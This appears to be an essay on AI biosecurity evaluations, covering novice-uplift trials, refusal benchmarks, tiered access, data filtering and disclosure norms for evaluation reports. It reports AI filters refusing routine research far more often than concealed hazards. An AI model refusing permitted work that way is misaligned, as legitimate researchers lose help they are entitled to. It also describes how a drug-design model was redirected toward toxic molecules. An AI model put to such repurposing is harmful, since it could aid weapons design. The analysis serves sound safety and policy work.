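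On a test of practical virology, novices with AI models averaged 28 per cent, novices without them 5 per cent, and experts without them 22 per cent. However, the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. Most of the question sets also went to one group of ten people, so the result covers many questions but rests on a small sample. The models gave no advantage on one long virology task for which everyone had received the key published paper, so they may help partly by finding the right source.

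Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran a randomised trial in a real laboratory. They assigned 153 people, mostly undergraduates with minimal laboratory experience, to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI models. Over eight weeks, the participants tried to teach themselves five tasks that together model how to produce a virus from a known genetic sequence. They worked with a type of virus common in gene therapy research. They received no instructions and had to choose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones.

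Four of the 77 people with AI models (5.2 per cent) completed the three tasks in the core sequence, as did five of the 76 without (6.6 per cent). With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8 per cent without AI and 40.4 per cent with it. They calculate that, at the success rate they saw without AI, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

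The researchers then pooled all five tasks in an unplanned analysis. They estimated that AI assistance made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95 per cent credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62, which includes both a modest hindrance and a more than twofold gain. People with AI models also got further through the work, with higher completion at 21 of the 22 steps tracked.

Both studies can be right. They used models of the same generation, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, but Zhang's participants had to produce correct answers, while Hong's had to do the work with their hands. Both of Hong's groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, probably because video shows technique better than text. The AI models also often gave wrong DNA sequences and materials, which a novice may not notice.

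A large gain in knowledge can produce only a small gain in the laboratory. Suppose a project has one planning step and four manual ones, and a novice has a 55 per cent chance of getting through each. Her chance of finishing is 0.55^5, or about 5 per cent. If an AI model raises her chance at the planning step to 80 per cent, her chance of finishing rises only to about 7 per cent. In a trial the size of Hong's, that would mean roughly two more successes, which could easily be luck.

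If trained technicians do the manual work, with a 95 per cent chance of success at each step, the same help with planning raises the chance of finishing from about 45 per cent to 65 per cent. *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a commentary on the two studies, identifies the important untested case as one in which a novice designs an experiment with AI and trained staff or an automated laboratory carries it out. If that is how AI would help an attacker, laboratories that accept outside orders are a good place to check what people are making.

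The trial is also a poor guide to what later models can do, and Hong and colleagues warn against using it as a worst-case estimate. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic applied stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4.8 in 2026 because of evidence that it could plausibly help people with basic technical training pursue known biological weapons. A developer can reasonably restrict some answers on this evidence, but it doesn't justify treating all of biology as dangerous.

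### Refusing too much and too little

An AI system can fail by answering a dangerous request or by refusing a legitimate one. If a developer measures only how often the system answers dangerous requests, a system that refuses every question about biology could get a perfect score.

*BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI agents, which can open files and run software, refuse hazardous biology requests and whether they also refuse routine work. A team of 14 experts wrote its 107 tasks. The 61 routine tasks come from published research, although many contain alarming words such as "pathogen". One involves designing molecules that bind to a snake toxin, as antivenom researchers do. The other 46 are fictional requests that conceal a hazard. One asks for help producing a protein without saying what it is, and only an agent that examines the attached file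 will discover that the protein is toxic.

The researchers ran each task three times on 16 configurations, each pairing a model with the software that operates it. Refusal rates ranged from 7 to 74 per cent on the routine tasks and from 1 to 62 per cent on the concealed hazards. Nearly every configuration refused the routine tasks more often than the concealed hazards.

Suppose a system receives 10,000 requests, ten of which conceal a hazard, and it refuses 40 per cent of the legitimate requests and 30 per cent of the hazardous ones. It will refuse 3,996 legitimate requests to stop three hazardous ones, and it will answer the other seven hazardous requests.

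Most refusals came from filters that the providers run separately from the model. GPT-5.5 itself refused only 4 per cent of the routine tasks, while its provider's filter blocked 40 per cent. Configurations that refused more routine tasks also refused more hazardous ones, with a correlation of 0.91 (1 would be perfect). Wintermute and colleagues conclude that the filters mainly react to the wording of a request. If so, a stricter filter will block more routine and hazardous tasks alike without getting better at telling them apart.

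These results may make the filters look worse than they are, because the experts wrote the hazardous tasks to avoid obvious warning words. A careless attacker would set off the filters more often. Wintermute and colleagues don't claim that a system should accept every routine task, since some of that research could be misused.

When the researchers asked the agents to judge whether a request was safe, some recognised slightly more of the concealed hazards. But in one configuration GPT-5.5 then refused 20 per cent of the routine tasks, compared with 4 per cent when it was only asked to do the work. At least part of the improvement may therefore come from refusing more often in general.

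*RefusalBench* (2026) tests more directly what triggers a refusal. Its prompts come in groups of three that describe the same task and differ only in the biological target and its official risk classification. If a system answers one and refuses another, the wording of the task can't be the reason.

Zhang and colleagues suggest giving plausible but false answers to dangerous questions instead of refusing them. A determined person who is refused knows to look elsewhere, whereas a false answer might waste her time. With error rates like these, that would be a bad policy, because an antivenom researcher whose question set off the filter would receive false biology without warning and might act on it. If she were refused, she would at least know that she needed another source.

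### Giving different people different answers

Applying the same rule to every user forces a developer to choose between obstructing researchers and helping attackers. Marshall and colleagues, most of whom work at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, instead sort biological questions by who should get an answer. Their benchmark, BioTIER, has 542 prompts, which 15 experts wrote by hand.

| Material | Prompts | Who should get an answer |
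|---|---|---|
| The most dangerous topics, such as evading the screening of DNA orders | 249 | No ordinary user, and only specially vetted people who test safeguards |
| Dual-use research, such as general methods for engineering viruses | 149 | Verified researchers |
| Ordinary biology, and harmless questions about risky subjects | 144 | Everyone |

A simple calculation can explain why three levels make sense. Let p be the chance that the person asking will misuse the answer, H the harm that the answer would add if she did, and B its benefit to an honest user. Refusing is better on average when

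pH > (1 − p)B.

As an invented example, suppose the benefit of an answer, B, is 1, and that one member of the public in 5,000 would misuse it, compared with one verified researcher in 100,000. If the harm from a misuse, H, is 10,000, the expected harm per answer is 2 for the public and 0.1 for verified researchers, so the system should answer only the researchers. If H is a million, the expected harm is 10 even for verified researchers, and the system should refuse nearly everyone. If H is 100, because the information is harmless or easy to find, the expected harm for the public is 0.02, and the system should answer everyone.

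Verification works by reducing p. *Know Your Scientist* (2026) adapts the checks that banks use against money laundering. Research institutions would vouch for their members, software would screen the biological sequences that the AI produces, and monitors would look for activity that doesn't match a user's stated purpose. Screening and monitoring matter because an honest institution can employ a dishonest person. But a capable scientist without an institution would have nobody to vouch for her, much as independent security researchers usually can't get OpenAI's least restricted cyber access.

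*A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026), published by NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, recommends that developers match their restrictions to the risk of each tool. This would limit the problem of students needing a sponsor, since they could use low-risk tools without one.

Marshall and colleagues tested 52 models as a member of the public would encounter them, asking each prompt ten times. A public model should refuse the 398 prompts in the first two rows of the table. The most permissive model refused 5.6 per cent of them, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused the most, at 96.4 per cent. Most models answered more than 98 per cent of the harmless prompts, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered only 76.3 per cent. The harmless prompts it refused were mostly close to the boundary, so this result doesn't mean that it refuses a quarter of ordinary biology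 questions.

Stricter safeguards don't have to cause many more refusals of harmless prompts. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 45.5 per cent of hazardous prompts in the first tests and 73.5 per cent in July 2026, while its answers to harmless prompts hardly changed. Over a similar period, GPT-5.5's refusal rate for hazardous prompts fell from 67.2 to 52.3 per cent. A test result can therefore be out of date within weeks, even if the model's name hasn't changed.

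A strict model also protects people less when others are permissive. The most permissive model gave substantive answers to 379 of the 398 hazardous prompts, and adding five more models raised the number answered only to 388. Marshall and colleagues scored whether a model answered, not whether the answer was right, so an attacker using an old model might get a lot of bad advice. But open-weight models are improving. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* puts them about four months behind closed models in capability, and concludes that strong safeguards on closed models offer little practical security if capable, permissive open models are freely available.

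A developer could use this as an excuse to answer everything, arguing that its own refusals change nothing. Shevlane and Dafoe's advice about publication applies here too, because if every developer reasons that way, none will refuse. A shared minimum standard would be more useful, and it would have to include open models. None of the open models that Marshall and colleagues tested refused even half of the hazardous prompts. A newer one may do better. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) says that the company's open-weight model refuses or redirects 88.9 per cent of harmful requests and complies with 81.5 per cent of harmless ones. Those are the company's own averages across many kinds of harm, so they aren't comparable with the BioTIER scores.

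### Removing knowledge from the training data

A developer can also try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model from the start. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-weight models from scratch and left documents about dual-use biology out of some models' training data.

The researchers drew up a list of keywords from about 24,000 documents on the subject. Their strong filter removed any document that contained at least two of them, or 8.42 per cent of the documents in the main phase of training and 9.36 per cent in a shorter final phase. In a gentler version, a small AI classifier reviewed the flagged documents from the final phase and restored those that seemed harmless, which reduced the share removed in that phase to 4.96 per cent. Filtering added less than 1 per cent to the computation required.

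O'Brien and colleagues measured what the models had learned with a public test of dual-use biology, which experts had designed as a fairly harmless substitute for questions about weapons. Someone who always chose the longest of the four answers would score 46 per cent, so the researchers removed questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone. They also made a second version that scored each possible answer separately, and on it the filtered models did no better than chance. On the multiple-choice version, the filtered models did worse than the unfiltered model but kept some knowledge or guessing ability.

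The filtered models scored close to the unfiltered model on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension. However, O'Brien and colleagues didn't test whether a virologist or a doctor would find the filtered models less useful. A keyword filter that removes one document in twelve surely removes some useful medical text along with the hazardous material. The researchers also studied small models that weren't trained to hold conversations, and a larger model might infer some of the missing facts from the remaining text.

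Later training can restore removed knowledge in open models, although filtering withstood this much better than the other safeguards in the study. The filtered models also still performed well when a question came with a passage containing the dangerous information needed to answer it. An attacker who already has the right paper can therefore still get help understanding it, and a model that can search the web may find the paper for her.

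O'Brien and colleagues point out that this weakness could be useful in a closed model. A developer could train one filtered model for everyone and connect it to a library of dual-use research only when a trusted user logs in. The public would use a model that doesn't contain the knowledge, and the developer would depend less on a filter that reacts to words. The developer would still have to decide whom to trust, and to protect the library from theft.

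O'Brien and colleagues also tried adding false biology to the training data. They found no compelling evidence that this worked better than filtering alone, and it sometimes increased the filtered models' scores on the dangerous subjects.

### What the biology testers should ask for

The biology testers found that volunteers with a public AI model did better on planning questions. That resembles Zhang's result, so they can tell the developer that the model improves planning, but they have no evidence that it would help a novice succeed in a laboratory. To learn more, they could ask trained technicians to judge whether the volunteers' plans would work, without carrying out any dangerous ones.

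They should also sort their questions into BioTIER's three levels before asking for a change. Suppose they decide that, of 60 questions, the model should refuse to answer 10 for nearly everyone, answer 20 only for verified researchers and answer 30 for everyone. If the volunteers improved mainly on the 30 open to everyone, they are learning ordinary biology from the model, and the developer should leave those answers alone. If they improved mainly on the 10 that the model should refuse, the developer has a specific set of answers to restrict.

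After the developer makes the change, the testers should run all 60 questions again and report how many dangerous questions the model answers and how many harmless ones it refuses. If the model now refuses nine of the ten most dangerous questions but also 15 of the 30 harmless ones, the developer needs a better filter. The testers should also put those ten dangerous questions to other public models and privately tell the developers of any that answer. Because safeguards can change within weeks, the testers should repeat the test every month and after each update.

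## Publishing enough for others to check a claim

The biology testers have told the developer which answers to restrict and must now decide what to tell everyone else. They want to let outsiders judge whether the public AI model helps novices plan dangerous work, without giving anyone that help. A developer that claims its model is safe has a similar problem, because its best evidence may be a set of dangerous questions that the model got wrong.

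Publishing a finding about what a model can do creates an attention hazard, but policy depends on such findings. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) points out that the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 expect developers of the most advanced models to assess severe risks but largely leave the methods undefined. Regulators therefore must judge each developer's method from its report. If the report is too vague, they may restrict a harmless model or let through a dangerous one.

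### The Frontier Model Forum's three tiers

In 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies, published a brief called *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, which divides the contents of a biological evaluation by who should receive them.

| Tier | Who receives it | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The public | The research question, field of biology, general method, participants' backgrounds, models tested, example tasks, method of analysis, main findings and limitations, plus full methods and results for public tests |
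| 2 | Trusted networks, such as government agencies, known researchers and other developers | The full threat scenario, detailed methods, detailed interpretation of the results, and an outline of how testers enhanced the model |
| 3 | The developer, the evaluator and, where appropriate, security agencies | Specific ways to exploit the model, training data and private test sets |

Eight of the 18 items can change tier depending on the results. For example, evaluators would normally publish the name of the model they tested. The Forum would withhold the name if the model has an exploitable weakness that could greatly increase biological risk, but would reveal it if the model is already public, so that outside security experts can help. The biology testers' model is public and may have such a weakness, so they get conflicting advice.

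I think the decision to name the tested model depends on whether the developer can repair it. If the developer can, the testers should wait for the repair and then publish the name. If the weights are public, an attacker can try the few leading open models in an afternoon, so withholding the name would barely delay him and would stop other researchers from repeating the test.

The Forum's members disagreed about whether to publish enhancements, the extra tools or training that testers use to get the best performance out of a model. Many experts wanted to publish them because a low score could mean either that the model is incapable or that the testers didn't try very hard. Others feared this would give attackers a list of useful methods. The Forum suggests that evaluators could publish how many hours they spent on enhancement, which would at least show how hard they tried.

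Some experts would also require more openness from a developer that claims its model lacks a dangerous ability. Details of a test the model failed are of little use to an attacker, and a false reassurance could lead to a release without safeguards. When a model does cross a danger threshold, the Forum accepts that researchers may publish little beyond the overall level of risk. That protects the public, but it makes alarming claims the hardest to check. Companies can gain from alarming claims too, which was Schneier's complaint about Mythos.

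### The STREAM reporting standard

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) turns the general aim of transparency into a checklist of 28 criteria. They cover the threat, how the test was built and graded, the methods used to draw out the model's abilities, the results, the comparison with people or other models, and the interpretation. A report earns one point for each criterion it satisfies and half a point for each it partly satisfies.

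Developers can leave out hazardous details without losing points if they show those details to an independent party, such as a government AI safety institute, which then adds a statement to the report. They can also black out parts of a sample question. In a model answer, McCaslin and colleagues hide the pathogen and about 600 words of laboratory procedure, but leave the headings visible and state that the question is of roughly average difficulty for the test. Readers can see that the test demands a detailed plan rather than just a fact, but they can't carry out the plan.

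STREAM also asks developers to state which scores would count as evidence of danger, and whether they chose them before running the test. A developer that chooses the threshold after seeing the score can always set it just above that score. In one example, the testers register in advance that a score below 60 per cent, the level novices achieve, would be strong evidence that a model lacks expert skill at solving laboratory problems. A higher score would only call for more testing.

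The standard rates only the report, so a developer could get full marks for honestly describing a useless test. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) presents a system for combining published test records and scoring how complete they are. It warns of "safetywashing", where developers treat a high completeness score as proof of good testing.

### What the biology testers can publish

The first version of STREAM covers fixed sets of questions put directly to a model, so the biology testers, who studied volunteers, have to adapt it. Suppose they recruited 80 people, gave 40 the AI model and the other 40 only web search, and asked everyone the same 60 questions. They could divide their findings as follows.

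| Item | Everyone | Trusted evaluators also get | The developer and security agencies also get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat | Novices with little money who plan to misuse a known pathogen, which the testers don't name | The full scenario | The steps where the model helped most |
| Testers | 40 volunteers in each group, their education and their experience with AI | How the testers recruited and screened them | Nothing more |
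| Baseline | Web search only, with the same time limit | The full instructions to both groups | Nothing more |
| Scores | Each group's average and margin of error | Averages for harmless, dual-use and highly dangerous questions | The answers behind the highest scores on dangerous questions |
| Sample questions | One harmless question in full and one dangerous one with the biology blacked out | The 20 dual-use questions | The ten most dangerous questions |
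| Failures | Dropouts, refusals, cheating and mistakes in running the study | Which kinds of question defeated both groups | Wording that got past the safeguards |

The most useful items are often the safest to publish. If none of ten volunteers with an AI model produces a workable plan, the true success rate could still be as high as 26 per cent at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, because

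1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.26.

If none of 100 volunteers succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. A developer that announces "no volunteer succeeded" without saying how many tried tells readers almost nothing about the success rate, and publishing the number would not help an attacker.

The study of novices by Zhang and colleagues shows that researchers can safely admit many failures. Some participants found test questions posted online, so the researchers stopped collecting data on one test early. People working on a long virology task never received a required section of the instructions. The researchers also couldn't rule out that participants without AI had secretly used it on another website, though they explain why most had little reason to.

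Publishing this much also lets readers catch mistakes. The paper's summary states that 89.6 per cent of participants with AI reported little difficulty getting dual-use information despite the models' safeguards. The main text states only that these participants gave no indication of difficulty. The researchers got this figure by having software analyse what participants wrote, and not mentioning an obstacle is different from reporting that there was none.

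### What developers leave out

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, checked the reports on three models from spring 2025 against STREAM: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For 16 of the 23 criteria they counted, at least one company had done part of what was required. No company met the other seven. None gave a sample question or a full account of how it drew out the model's abilities, and none said what result would have proved its conclusion wrong.

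All three researchers had helped write STREAM, so they were marking companies against their own standard, which didn't exist when the companies wrote their reports. They did invite each company to dispute its marks. They chose companies that already disclosed more than most, so the rest of the industry would probably have scored lower.

A seemingly harmless omission can mislead readers. OpenAI reported that o3 and an earlier model, o1, both scored 59 per cent on a virology test with one right answer per question. SecureBio, which created the test, later ran it in a harder format where several answers could be right, and o3 scored 44 per cent against 35 per cent for o1. The easier format may have hidden a real improvement. SecureBio hadn't yet published its recommended format when OpenAI wrote the report, but OpenAI could have warned readers that the easier one might not distinguish between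 strong models.

In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, written for the research organisation Epoch AI, Ho and Berg (2025) looked at eight companies and found that outsiders could interpret the public question sets, but that the companies described most other tests too briefly for anyone to tell what they measured. In one trial, Anthropic set its threshold for significant extra risk at five times the score of people using only the internet. Those people scored 25 per cent, so the threshold would be 125 per cent. This might make sense if scores could exceed 100 per cent, but Anthropic didn't give the range of possible scores.

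Anthropic had also withheld its marking guide, and Ho and Berg accepted that such a guide might reveal something dangerous. But knowing the range of possible scores wouldn't help anyone build a weapon. They concluded that infohazards were "unlikely to be the full story", and noted that companies have an incentive to underreport dangerous abilities because such findings bring extra restrictions. Haste is a more innocent explanation, since companies often write these reports shortly before a commercial release.

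Anthropic received the most criticism even though it had disclosed the most. It had described ten biological evaluations for Claude Opus 4, while Ho and Berg could find nothing at the time from xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek about whether they had done any. Ho and Berg also thought Anthropic was largely right to add safeguards, because the evidence couldn't rule out a serious risk.

Some of the gaps have legal causes. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), researchers who study how AI helps people make weapons, or who publish the results, may accidentally break national security laws or the treaties banning biological and chemical weapons. They often use harmless substitute tasks, such as making a medicine or growing low-risk bacteria. Hong and colleagues took this approach in their laboratory trial.

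A harmless substitute task makes it much easier to publish sample questions and failures. But readers have to trust that it is about as hard as the dangerous task, and a detailed comparison of the two could itself be hazardous. Evaluators should show that comparison to an outside specialist who can report whether it is fair. Some evidence remains unavailable because governments classify much of what they know about how other states use AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that evaluators still report their results in varying detail and sometimes withhold them.

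Public tests also have gaps. Reflection AI's November 2026 report on its open-weight model Beam concluded, partly from a study with human participants, that Beam adds no material biological weapons capability beyond that of existing open models. For chemistry, the company used a public set of questions that leaves out information too sensitive to release. It warns that a high score doesn't prove that a model could help make a chemical weapon. A high score doesn't show whether the model also knows the omitted information, though a low score would be reassuring.

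### Two decisions to publish

*Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (Urbina, Lentzos and Invernizzi, 2022) describes an experiment with a model that designs medicines. According to the review article *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, the researchers reversed the model's scoring so that it sought toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. In under six hours it produced tens of thousands of candidates, including known chemical weapons and new molecules predicted to be even more toxic. Nobody made or tested any of them, so the experiment showed how easily someone could redirect such a model, but not whether the new molecules were as toxic as predicted.

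The researchers published the idea and withheld the operational details. The idea wasn't very rare, since anyone who can teach a model to avoid toxicity must already have a way to predict it, but publishing it still drew attention to it. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022) presented the paper as a "wake-up call" for drug companies, many of which might never have considered the danger. Hendrix's *Researchers Warn AI for Drug Discovery Could Make Biochemical Weapons* reports that the researchers recommended more ethical training for science students and an industry code of conduct under which companies would secure their technology.

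Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons* reports that the researchers also briefed the White House's science office, and that Filippa Lentzos hoped the work would be a starting point for policy. The briefing shows that officials were interested, but not that the work made anyone safer.

Von Csefalvay (2022), in *A different shade of grey*, called the danger an "unreasonable spectre" and remarked that the world already had enough chemical weapons. If existing weapons are all an attacker needs, the experiment was less alarming than it sounded, but publishing it also did less harm. A stricter critic could argue that the researchers shouldn't have run the model at all, because a thought experiment would have supported the same recommendations without creating a list of molecules that somebody might steal. I think the demonstration was worth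 doing once, because companies can easily dismiss a thought experiment. Repeating the demonstration would create another list and add little to the warning.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their own paper creates an attention hazard, because showing how well novices perform with AI may teach people that expertise is no longer much of a barrier. They published anyway because concealment would "obscure a rapidly changing risk landscape" and delay better access controls, training and regulation. They reported overall results and left out instructions that could help someone do harm.

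They have a stronger case for publishing than Urbina and colleagues did. The models were already public, so an attacker could find out how useful they were just by asking them questions. The people who needed the warning included regulators, laboratories and developers in many countries, and nobody could have briefed them all in private. This argument justifies publishing the main result and enough of the method to check it, but not the dangerous questions, because people can be warned of the risk without seeing them.

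### The case for withholding more

Someone who favours more secrecy can object that hazards accumulate across reports. One report might describe a threat, another might name the most helpful model, and another might reveal the step where most novices fail. Each may be harmless alone, but an attacker who reads all three learns which tool to use and what kind of expert to recruit. Evaluators who check only their own report will miss this, so before publishing they should ask someone who reads many such reports what theirs would add to the rest.

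Published questions can also end up in a model's training data and ruin the test. Reed and colleagues recommend publishing a single example. This does little damage to a large test but more to one with 33 questions, the size of one of Anthropic's private tests.

Some may object that very few people can check a virology test. If there are 50 such experts, evaluators could give them the details in private and tell everyone else only the conclusion. This justifies restricting the biology but not the rest, because people don't need to know any virology to notice that 125 per cent is a strange threshold or that silence isn't the same as a report. The evaluators would also have to choose the 50, and might leave out a critic who would have found a mistake.

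I would therefore withhold more about the threat, the dangerous questions and the steps where novices fail, but publish nearly everything about numbers, comparisons and errors. Under the testers' table, even trusted evaluators don't see the most dangerous questions. The testers could go further and publish only the harmless sample question, if a specialist confirms that the dangerous questions are relevant and about as difficult as the testers claim.

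### Who controls the redactions

An outside specialist's statement is weak evidence if the developer can edit it. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed editorial independence for evaluators in September 2026. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reports, citing two people familiar with the talks, that in early October both companies were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. The companies were worried about trade secrets, which can overlap with the information needed to judge a model's risk.

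Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their conclusions and what they published. It reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it redacts only confidential information and lets evaluators disclose whether it made major redactions.

A developer's control over what evaluators publish can also be indirect. After investigating the Hugging Face attack, METR and Redwood Research said that OpenAI's redactions and suggestions had removed nothing else important to their conclusions. But they also said that their worry about discouraging developers from inviting evaluators in after serious incidents had influenced some of their decisions about what to write and redact.

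OpenAI named four outside assessors in November. One of them, Apollo Research, will work inside the company for four months, but OpenAI may withhold information because of security risks, technical difficulty or intellectual property, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, though the terms the article describes come largely from the companies' announcements. Apollo could make these exceptions easier to judge by publishing how often OpenAI used each one. If OpenAI cited intellectual property 40 times and security twice, readers would know that danger wasn't the main reason it withheld information.

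*Question mark over AI giants' audits*, an opinion article in the Financial Express, proposes that an independent reviewer with security expertise decide what to withhold. Companies could correct errors and point out dangerous details. The published version would include the evaluator's conclusion, the reasons for any redactions and any serious disagreement. This resembles Navaie's committee, but it takes the decision away from the company whose product is being tested.

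### Reviewing and lifting a restriction

The Frontier Model Forum suggests sharing a specific weakness more widely once the developer has fixed it, or after a set period such as 12 months. A fix is the better condition, because an unfixed weakness can still be exploited after that period. If the biology testers' model runs only on the developer's servers, the testers could wait until it passes three monthly tests in a row, then publish its name and the kinds of dangerous question it used to answer. They should keep the exact wording of the questions private for as long as it works on other models.

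If the weights are public, no fix is coming, so the 12-month date should lead to a review rather than automatic publication. The reviewers should check whether the information has become public some other way, whether barriers such as DNA screening have improved, and whether the restriction is hindering defensive work. At least one reviewer should be someone from outside the developer who took no part in the original decision.

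Evaluators keep test questions secret for two reasons. One is to keep them out of training data, which stops mattering when the evaluators retire the test. The other is to keep dangerous material from attackers, which may matter for decades. When the testers replace their 60 questions, they can publish the 30 harmless ones at once and have a specialist review the 20 dual-use ones. The 10 most dangerous should stay private.

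Some events should bring the review forward. If the details leak, defenders need to know immediately. If the developer has done nothing after 90 days, the testers should publish a warning without the details, as the company with the software flaw would.

The testers should also agree in advance that if nobody carries out the review, the scores, methods and model's name will automatically become public, so that a developer can't hide an embarrassing result by never arranging the review. The dangerous questions should stay restricted, but the testers should publish a note saying that the review is overdue and who was responsible for it.
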